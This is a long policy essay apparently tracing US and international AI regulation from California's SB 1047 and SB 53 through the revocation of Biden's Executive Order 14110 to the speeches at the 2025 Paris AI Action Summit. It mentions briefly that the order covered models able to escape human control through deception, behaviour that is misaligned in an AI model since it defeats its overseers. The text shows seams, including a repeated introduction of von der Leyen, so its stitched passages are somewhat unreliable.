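On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise on new rules. One of its leaders was Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047 whose AI startup had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). The group, called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published its final report in June 2025. Wiener then amended another bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

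*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described it as a light-touch measure that relies on transparency. The bill covers "catastrophic risks", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Companies must explain whether and how they assess and reduce these risks, but the state does not tell them what standard to meet.

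| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a new model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report |
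| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on critical risks |

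Wiener narrowed SB 53 several times. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Besides publishing information, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months.

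The new law keeps the feature that Newsom had criticised most, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with no exception for basic functions, and adds a second test based on the size of the company. He may have changed his mind after the experts reported. More likely, he could accept a crude threshold for a duty to publish, but not for a duty that could block a product or lead to a penalty of tens of millions of dollars. If so, the burden on developers influenced the veto more than his message suggests.

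The lighter bill, SB 53, also divided the opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had called SB 1047 "broken at its core" and beyond amendment, took the position "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, together with TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which had signed the California Chamber's letter in 2024, still opposed the new bill, as did the Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group. Anthropic supported it. The committee noted that some groups might have changed their positions again after the last amendments. At least part of the industry, then, had objected to the size of the burden, which legislators could reduce.

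SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and the state has not yet reported on how well companies comply. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized, aggregated summary of safety incidents, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can read the frameworks and model reports on companies' websites, but the law exempts the incident reports from public records requests.

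There is no sound basis for deciding whether the predictions of 2024 were right. OpenAI and Encina never said how many people or companies would leave California, so no later count could prove them wrong. SB 53 is a poor test of what SB 1047 would have done, because it lacks the audits, the ban on risky releases and the large penalties that worried opponents most. Investment in AI also depends on many things other than Californian law. A useful study would compare frontier developers in California with those in other states before and after 2026, but this would be difficult because a developer cannot escape SB 53 just by moving its headquarters.

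Leaving California has also become a less attractive way to avoid frontier rules, because New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws too. In the autumn of 2026, as OpenAI unveiled its GPT-6 Astra model, the lawmakers behind the three state laws asked the leading companies for an independently verified agreement to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. None of the three laws requires such an agreement.

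## The revocation of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order set a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and California's legislators later used the same number in SB 1047. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later, his administration said the order's requirements would stifle companies and threaten American leadership in technology.

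The order was unusually long. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, counted 136 reports, guidance documents, plans and other deliverables in it. At a House Oversight Committee hearing in March 2024, he said that only two executive orders had ever been longer, both concerning the manual for courts martial (*White House Overreach on AI*, hearing transcript, 2024). Most of the text consisted of instructions to federal agencies, and the reporting duties for companies that built AI took up about a page.

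### What the order required

The order required the commerce secretary to collect reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a large general-purpose model that performed well at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

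A company had to tell the government about

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, and what it had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, these duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report its location and computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

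Biden's legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The reporting duties did not require developers to get a licence or let the government block a release, so a developer could have reported alarming test results and released the model anyway. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, a company had to hand over only the results of tests it had chosen to run. SB 1047 would have gone much further by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

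Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the order as codifying the voluntary commitments of July 2023. The order also partly filled a gap in those commitments by requiring the largest developers to tell the government, but not the public, how they protected their model weights.

The instructions to agencies covered workers, consumers, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. NIST had 270 days to write safety guidelines. The Treasury had to advise banks on cybersecurity, and the defence and homeland security departments had to try using AI to find flaws in government software. Some instructions could have led to binding rules. The order required Commerce to propose that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models, and officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure.

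Biden's order also made a case for innovation. The second of its eight principles was that responsible innovation and competition "will allow the United States to lead in AI". The order promised to attract foreign talent, support small developers and stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against rivals. Andreessen and Horowitz later made a similar complaint about large firms in their Little Tech agenda, but they wanted fewer rules, while Biden wanted stronger enforcement of competition law.

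### The case against the order

At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order, citing free speech. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he claimed that the homeland security secretary had used AI to censor political speech and promised to ban such censorship "on day one".

Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress were attacking the order's legal basis. Axios (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained that Biden had used emergency powers on AI developers but not to speed up permits for semiconductor factories. Senator Mike Rounds said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. Twenty state attorneys general also wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to object.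 The Utah Attorney General, who led the group, explained that they thought the Defense Production Act allowed a president to order the production of military materials but not to supervise the development of a new technology.

Commerce gave its fullest answer in a rule proposed in September 2024 in the Federal Register (2024). It relied on a section of the act that lets the government demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The department argued that makers of military equipment were already using AI, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for them. This argument supports a reporting requirement much better than the attorneys general acknowledged. It is a weaker basis for permanent supervision, and Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, had some reason to complain that the new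 powers had "no logical sunset". Trump revoked the order before any court had settled the question.

Neither the legal objection nor the objection to the order's provisions on equity depended on what the reports cost companies. The order said the administration "cannot--and will not--tolerate" AI that disadvantaged people who already lacked equal opportunity, and it listed disinformation among the harms of irresponsible use. Fox News reported that the attorneys general had warned that the government could use its control over AI for political ends, such as censoring a model's answers in the name of fighting disinformation.

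The order's critics were describing something it might have led to. At first, companies had to report test results concerning biological weapons, software attacks, the use of AI to influence events, and models that could copy themselves. But the order's definition of red-teaming also mentioned "discriminatory outputs", so later guidance could have extended the reports to the kind of content that worried the critics.

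At the March 2024 hearing, Mace also called "the risk that we relinquish our current lead in AI to China" the biggest national security concern around AI, and said losing that lead could be catastrophic for military preparedness. This is the claim that caution is the greater danger, at least for national security, because she ranked losing the lead above every other security risk from AI. She said the duty to share sensitive data might scare developers away or send them abroad, but gave no example of a developer that had stopped work or left.

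Mace's other argument was stronger. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and Mace doubted that Commerce could protect a record of where the largest computing clusters were. She cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who had called such a record a "target list" for foreign adversaries. Commerce later acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The government could have reduced the risk by collecting less data or guarding it better.

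Three of the four witnesses opposed the order. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said that it moved the country from a permissionless approach to a precautionary one. Adam Thierer, by then at the R Street Institute, said it treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". That description would fit a licensing system, which the order did not create. Thierer was more persuasive in arguing that the order's open-ended instructions to agencies could lead to a regulatory regime that Congress had never approved.

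Gerry Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress had left the president little choice. He said it had passed 31 laws since the start of 2023, half of them to name post offices, and none of the 28 AI bills that Chilson had mentioned. He also quoted the researcher Rumman Chowdhury's remark that "Brakes help you drive faster." That remark, like Harris's "false choice", is about regulation in general, and Connolly offered no evidence that this order had sped anything up.

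In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas", combining the economic and political complaints in one sentence. The platform did not specify which provisions hindered innovation, or how. In place of the order, the party offered support for AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

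The promise pleased the investors who had argued against AI regulation a year earlier. On a podcast explaining why he and Andreessen supported Trump, Horowitz read the sentence aloud and said it "sounds like a good plan to me", according to Fortune (2024). He said they had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner. Andreessen said he worried that the United States would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China moved ahead. A lobbyist for BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, saw "a lot of similarity" between the AI policies of the Trump and Biden administrations.

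### The two orders of January 2025

On 20 January, Trump revoked Biden's order in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). It cancelled 78 orders and memoranda, on subjects from vaccines to offshore drilling, and Biden's AI order, Order 14110, was number 59 on the list. The opening section of Trump's order attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". It mentioned AI only in the title of Biden's order, so it gave no specific reason for revoking that order.

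The White House gave its reason for the revocation on 23 January in *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed that policy. It also gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's own use of AI, and called for an action plan, which the White House published in July.

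The order of 20 January revoked Executive Order 14110, though many accounts credit this second order, Order 14179. Order 14179 itself refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and a note in the U.S. Code attributes the revocation to the January 20 order. The mistake is understandable, because the White House fact sheet published with Order 14179, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), said that the order "revokes the Biden AI Executive Order".

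The fact sheet also made a stronger claim than Order 14179 itself. The order said that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The fact sheet called Biden's order "dangerous" and said that its "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would "stifle private sector innovation and threaten American technological leadership". Neither document discussed possible harms from AI.

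### Whether the order threatened American leadership

By January 2025 the companies covered by Biden's order had complied with it mostly by answering questions. On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it thought were developing the most powerful models. By October they had reported their training plans, large computing clusters and red-team test results, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

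The rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 would have made the survey mandatory every quarter. Companies would have told the department their plans for the next six months and then had 30 days to answer its questions. Commerce never finalized the rule, but its notice contains the best available estimate of the burden. The department thought that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced", and that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all the new respondents.

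The agency's estimate of about 5,000 hours a year equals the work of two or three full-time employees for the entire industry. If 15 companies had shared it equally, each would have spent about 333 hours a year. An agency has an incentive to understate the burden of its own rule, so the true figure may have been higher. Even at ten times the estimate, the expense would have been negligible for companies that could afford to train such models.

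The fact sheet also referred to companies *deploying* AI, meaning those that use it in their products and services. The reporting duties applied to them only if they also built very large models or owned very large clusters. The order could still affect them through other rules, such as a regulation, cited by Defense One (2024), that applied existing bans on discrimination in health programmes to AI systems.

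No developer appears to have published how much the reports cost it or named a model that they delayed. Neither the platform nor the fact sheet cited such a case. OpenAI praised the order in its August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the new US AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their models before release, which the order did not require.

Praise from large developers is weak evidence that a rule is harmless, because it could reflect regulatory capture. But this order required no reports from a startup unless it trained an enormous model or acquired an enormous computing cluster, so it was poorly suited to keeping small firms out. Some groups outside the leading developers objected. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that a compute threshold might miss high-performing models and burden open-source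 projects. The first concern resembles the objection Newsom had just made when he vetoed SB 1047.

The administration's best defence is that the fact sheet was partly a prediction. Commerce expected the number of covered companies to grow, although it could have raised the thresholds. Officials were working on rules for cloud companies and had instructions to move towards mandatory guidelines for infrastructure. Chilson thought the order defined AI so broadly that the resulting rules might reach ordinary software, such as insurance models and financial tools. A president who feared those later rules had a reason to stop them early. But the duties the order had actually imposed were too light to threaten the country's lead, and nobody can now measure the effect of rules that agencies never wrote.

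### What ended and what survived

AccessWDUN (2025) reported that the agencies' work under the order was "largely done" by the time Trump revoked it, and that the reporting duty was one major piece still in force. The revocation therefore changed less than the language around it suggested.

| Part of Biden's AI policy | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reports on large models, safety tests and computing clusters | Ended on 20 January 2025 |
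| Proposed rule requiring quarterly reports | Never became final |
| Budget office memoranda on federal use and purchase of AI | Replaced in April 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed in June 2025, and kept testing models |
| Separate order offering federal land for AI data centres | Kept in January 2025, replaced in July |

The budget office's memoranda governed how agencies could use AI. The first, M-24-10, set extra safeguards for systems that could affect people's safety or rights, and M-24-18 covered buying AI. Their replacements, M-25-21 and M-25-22, directed agencies to adopt AI faster, dropped most of the earlier language on equity, and merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact AI". Officials whose task was to remove barriers to AI still kept several of Biden's precautions, at least for the government's own use. Agencies had to test high-impact systems before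 using them, assess their likely effects, monitor the results and provide human oversight.

AISI also survived, but in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. His statement misdescribes the institute's powers, because AISI could not regulate anyone. Its guidance was voluntary, and companies chose whether to let it test their models.

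CAISI continued much of AISI's work, making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Security had also been a focus under Biden, whose national security memorandum of October 2024 made AISI the government's centre for testing advanced models. Lutnick added the tasks of assessing foreign AI systems and resisting what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones.

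In the week of the revocation, Trump kept a Biden order that helped companies build by setting aside federal land for AI data centres (Shivaram, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*). He revoked it in July 2025, when he signed his own order to speed up construction, which also called for using federal land, according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders*.

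In February 2026, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Forcing a company to supply a product is a much heavier demand than asking it for reports. It is also closer to the act's original purpose of supplying the military, so someone who thought Biden had misused the law could support Hegseth without contradiction.

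In June 2026 the administration again began to seek early knowledge of the most powerful models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a new order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government secure early access to some frontier models. It also planned classified benchmarks for the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. Biden's order had required developers to report their own tests of some of the same abilities, whereas developers can refuse to take part in the new framework. The new order ruled out any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model, which Biden's reporting rules had not included either.

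### The five questions

Critics said the order would hurt innovation and so weaken America's lead in AI. Mace said it would also weaken the military. Companies would bear the loss of innovation, and the whole country would bear the other losses.

Mace was also the only one who clearly ranked that loss above other dangers. The platform and the fact sheet called Biden's order "dangerous" but never compared its danger with that of AI. Strictly, they made the cost claim with very high stakes, but a reader who saw a safety policy called "dangerous", with no mention of danger from the technology, could easily conclude that the policy was the greater danger.

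Republicans accused the order's supporters of seeking political control. Trump spoke of censorship, the party's platform referred to "Radical Leftwing ideas", and the attorneys general spoke of political ends. Andreessen's charge that people were exploiting fear of AI for profit was much less prominent, although Vance warned in July 2024 that overregulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

Order 14148 then ended the companies' duty to report. Order 14179 began the review of what agencies had done and made dominance the goal of American AI policy. Less than three weeks later, Vance presented that policy in Paris.

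## The speeches at the Paris AI Action Summit, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The title of the second, the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, had already omitted the word "safety", and its agenda covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety. Sixteen AI companies still promised in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit.

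The French government's aim for Paris was "more sustainable AI working for collective progress and in the public interest", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*. In *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), the DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, called the summit's emphasis on competition and growth a significant change in AI policymaking.

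Safety had a modest place at the summit. The first full International AI Safety Report, backed by the Bletchley countries and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, came out on 29 January, less than two weeks before the summit. The governments that signed the summit's final statement did not mention the report in it. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, research on managing AI risk progressed at side events while political momentum waned in the main hall.

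### Vance's case against restriction

In *Remarks*, his speech on 11 February, Vance (2025) said that people at conferences on new technology tend to be "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite. He said that restricting its development now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". He added that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

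Hardly anyone could disagree with that last sentence, because regulation is excessive only if it does more harm than good. The dispute is about which rules are excessive, and Vance was not very specific. He named the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and its data protection law, the GDPR. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, which had entered into force six months earlier.

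As evidence that light regulation works, Vance offered a forecast that over half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. He attributed America's lead to its "open regulatory environment". But the country also had deep capital markets and the leading chip designers, and the forecast does not show how much of the lead was due to regulation rather than to these. Vance had been in office for three weeks, and American developers had stayed ahead while working under Biden's executive order for most of the previous fifteen months.

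Vance's complaint about small firms was more concrete: he said that under the GDPR they face endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines, and that some have simply blocked European users. Compliance could plausibly burden small firms more, since a company with ten employees may need much the same legal advice as one with ten thousand. This is a complaint about cost, and the usual remedy is to give small firms lighter duties. Vance promised laws that would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field", but did not explain whether this would allow lighter duties for small firms.

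He also promised that the coming AI action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The word "precautionary" is part of Adam Thierer's vocabulary, but "overly" leaves room for some precaution.

Vance then turned to energy and manufacturing, saying the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories. He thought too many of America's friends were deindustrializing and driving reliable power off their grids. A shortage of electricity can hold back AI, but a country can build quickly and still test models carefully, because requiring tests for dangerous abilities does not delay a power station. Macron had made a similar case for electricity the evening before without attacking safety.

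Vance regarded some AI as dangerous. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda, and he promised to keep dangerous capabilities from America's adversaries. He also worried that "massive players" would use AI to censor people. In each case the danger comes from whoever controls the technology. Vance did not discuss unintentional harm, including from systems that do not do what their makers intended, which had also worried the governments at Bletchley.

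### Why he treated the loss as permanent

Vance compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, the first steel that factories could make cheaply in bulk. He said the new industrial revolution "will never come to pass" if overregulation deters innovators from taking the necessary risks.

The word "never" makes this a claim about permanent loss. A legislature can repeal a rule it regrets, but if the loss is permanent, repeal won't reverse it. Even a small chance of such a loss then becomes a strong reason to reject the rule.

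This argument applies the precautionary principle to regulation. Anyone who accepts it for AI rules but rejects it for AI itself needs to explain why, since the harms feared from AI in 2023 would also be irreversible.

Vance gave little reason to think that the loss would be permanent. Trump had just cancelled Biden's order with a signature. Steam power also survived safety rules. Congress required steamboat inspections in 1838, after a series of deadly boiler explosions, and tightened the law in 1852. Vance's supporters could reply that Congress waited for decades, until people had seen how boilers failed, which is roughly the order Thierer recommends. That is a fair argument for regulating later, but it does not show that early rules would have stopped the industrial revolution for good.

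Rivalry between countries is a stronger reason to think that caution could cause a permanent loss. If Western governments held AI back, other countries would presumably carry on, and the AI revolution would happen there instead. Vance warned that buying subsidized technology from authoritarian states meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would entrench itself and seize the nation's information infrastructure. On the day of the speech, the R Street Institute explicitly linked this danger to regulation, arguing that heavy rules would cripple Western technology companies and let autocratic governments fill the gap. A country that has built its networks on foreign equipment cannot easily replace it, so the loss might well last for decades.

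The argument holds only if a rule slows Western developers appreciably, Chinese developers gain from the delay, and their customers become dependent on them. Neither Vance nor R Street linked such a slowdown to a particular AI safety rule. Chinese developers also work under state controls. China was "pushing for control at home while promoting open-source AI abroad", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

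Vance closed with a story about the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He had held Lafayette's sword the day before, and he said it made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. If countries chose to hold themselves back on AI, he said, they would alter their GDP and the stock market, and also "the very future of the project" that Lafayette and the American Founders had begun.

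He then softened the point, saying it did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window". "But focus matters", he said, and the focus now had to be on opportunity.

Vance made only a small concession on safety. He accepted that some concerns were legitimate, but he named none of them and set no condition for returning to them. The concession came right after the largest claim in the speech, that holding back would endanger a political order as well as an economy. There he came very close to claiming that caution is the greater danger, but he never weighed the loss against the harm AI might do. Comparing AI to a sword also made his conclusion easier to reach, because a sword does nothing until someone picks it up.

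### The charge that incumbents want safety rules

Vance said the people "most aggressively demanding" regulation were very often those who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent, but he did not name a company or a rule.

Economists have studied regulatory capture since at least 1971, when George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose every AI developer needed a licence costing $5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. If the startup closed as a result, the large company might gain far more than the licence cost, so it could sensibly support the rule even if the licence made nobody safer.

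The charge of capture holds only if the rule applies to smaller rivals, burdens them more than the incumbent, and earns the incumbent more by reducing competition than it costs to follow. Such a rule may still be worth having. A ban on home-made spirits benefits licensed distilleries, but it also protects drinkers from methanol. A legislator who suspects capture can ask whether a narrower rule that exempts small developers would protect the public as well. If it would, and the incumbent still opposes the exemption, the suspicion is probably right.

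The best evidence for Vance's charge is from May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee that an agency be created to license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Licensing is an unusually good way to keep competitors out, because an agency can delay or refuse their applications. But Altman also asked the senators not to slow down smaller companies and open-source developers.

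Large developers were less keen on binding rules when legislators wrote them. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 in California. The most powerful incumbents in Paris were hardly demanding what Vance called "the most aggressive regulation". Altman told Sky News there that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", the Los Angeles Times reported. Many people at the summit pressed the EU to soften its rules, according to the Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. The article quoted Sundar Pichai, head of Google's parent company Alphabet, on how much European productivity depended on using AI.

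A defender of the capture argument could say that companies want only rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves, and that SB 1047 was not such a rule. This is consistent with the theory, but it makes the companies' opposition evidence against capture in the case of SB 1047. The charge of capture therefore has to be argued for each rule separately and cannot discredit safety rules in general. It is much more convincing as a criticism of a general licence than of a reporting duty for the largest developers.

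Anthropic is a harder case, since it gave SB 1047 cautious support and then backed SB 53. Most startups fell outside both bills, so Anthropic had little to gain from the bills' effect on small firms. It might still have gained if the rules had slowed a well-funded newcomer close to the frontier, or a rival that published its model weights. That possibility is a reason to examine the thresholds closely, but it has no bearing on whether the tests and reports would be useful.

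Vance told leaders to be suspicious when an incumbent asks for regulation. Companies can also profit from weaker rules, so the same suspicion is reasonable when an incumbent asks for less regulation. Some people who worry about AI have no product to protect. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander in charge of modernizing the alliance's forces, warned around the time of the summit that people would one day have to find ways to control AI or lose control of everything.

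### What Macron, von der Leyen and Modi said

On the evening of 10 February, Macron tried to attract investors. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France from French and foreign sources, which he said was on the same scale as recent American announcements, given the size of the two markets. He offered investors 35 sites for data centres and plenty of low-carbon electricity, more than 75% of it nuclear. France had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before. He joked that his friend across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", but in France it was "plug, baby, plug".

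Macron shared much of Vance's impatience. "We are most of the time too slow," he said, and he called the summit a wake-up call for Europe. He wanted to simplify rules, "synchronize with the rest of the world" and approve data centres the way France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with a clear timeline, streamlined procedures and somebody in charge. Most of the delays he described were in permits, authorizations and clinical trials. He said little that evening about safety testing, but he promised to keep protecting copyright and children.

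The next day, shortly after Vance gave his speech and left, Macron defended regulation directly. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025). DW reported that he again favoured cutting red tape but argued that people would need regulation to trust AI.

In Macron's argument, regulation could increase the use of AI instead of reducing it. People and companies may avoid technology they do not trust, and a rule could give them reason to trust it. Whether that happens depends on the rule, and the argument needs evidence as much as Vance's does.

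Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, also tied safety to adoption. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she still called the meeting "the third Summit on AI safety". She noted that three generations of ever more powerful models had appeared since the summits began, and that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. Governments had treated such forecasts in 2023 as a reason to study the dangers, but she went on to talk about accelerating Europe.

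Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, rejected the view that Europe had fallen behind for good. She said the AI race was far from over and that "global leadership is still up for grabs." If she was right, Europe's existing rules had not ended its chance to lead, and it could still correct any mistakes in them. She thought Europe should concentrate on bringing AI into its industries, where it had data and expertise, instead of copying other countries.

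Von der Leyen defended the AI Act partly on economic grounds, arguing that it gave 450 million people one set of safety rules, where companies might otherwise have faced 27 national ones. OpenAI had used similar reasoning against SB 1047. Von der Leyen also said that "safety is in the interest of business", but she conceded that Europe had to cut red tape and promised to do so.

She also announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion. A group of AI providers, investors and industrial companies had pledged €150 billion, and the Commission's initiative would add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

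These sums were pledges and targets, so they don't show how much companies later spent. They are weak evidence against the idea that European rules had already driven AI investors away, since investors made the French pledges six months after the AI Act entered into force. Critics of the act could answer that investors would have pledged even more without it.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was concerned instead about the Global South falling behind. In the address published by the Indian Prime Minister's Office, he said that its countries most lacked computing power, talent, data and money. He proposed pooling resources and building open-source systems. He called for "collective global efforts to establish governance and standards" that would address risks and build trust, and said governance should also promote innovation and spread access. He mentioned cybersecurity, disinformation,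 deepfakes and biased data. His only comment on machines that might surpass human intelligence was that humans alone held the key to their shared future.

China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules, according to the Los Angeles Times, while Chinese officials criticized Western limits on access to AI. So leaders with very different interests all feared being left behind, or being kept behind by others. Among them, only Vance treated concern about safety as a main cause of falling behind. Even so, according to the Oman Observer, there was some agreement that 2025 was not the year for new AI regulation.

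### The final statement and the countries that refused it

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set six priorities, including wider access to AI, good conditions for innovation, and sustainable growth. It listed safety as one of seven qualities that AI should have. It commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". It did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and it set no new safety duties for developers.

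The governments gave more detail on other subjects. Nine countries founded a platform for AI in the public interest, and this was the first of these summits at which governments discussed AI's energy use. They also wanted to avoid "market concentration". Vance shared that worry, but unlike him they did not conclude that AI needed fewer rules.

The French list of signatories includes 57 states (Estonia is listed twice), among them China, India, Japan and all 27 EU members. It also includes international bodies, research institutes and one AI company, Hugging Face. Press reports put the number of countries as high as 61. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, several other participants in the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the French list, though this does not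 prove that they refused.

The United States gave no official reason for not signing the summit statement, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. If so, the refusal had little to do with the burden of safety rules, since the statement imposed none.

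Britain's objection was nearly the opposite of Vance's. A spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

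A footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI. This can hardly explain Britain's refusal to sign, because the footnote followed the approach of the earlier summits, whose declarations Britain had signed. However, the Bletchley Declaration had discussed cybersecurity and biotechnology, which the Paris text left out. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested that Britain might have been defending the Bletchley legacy. That fits the official explanation, though Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington.

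### Responses to the summit

According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, people who worked on AI safety had expected governments to respect the Bletchley process even if their priorities changed, and they left the summit wondering where to go next. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had urged governments not to sign the statement.

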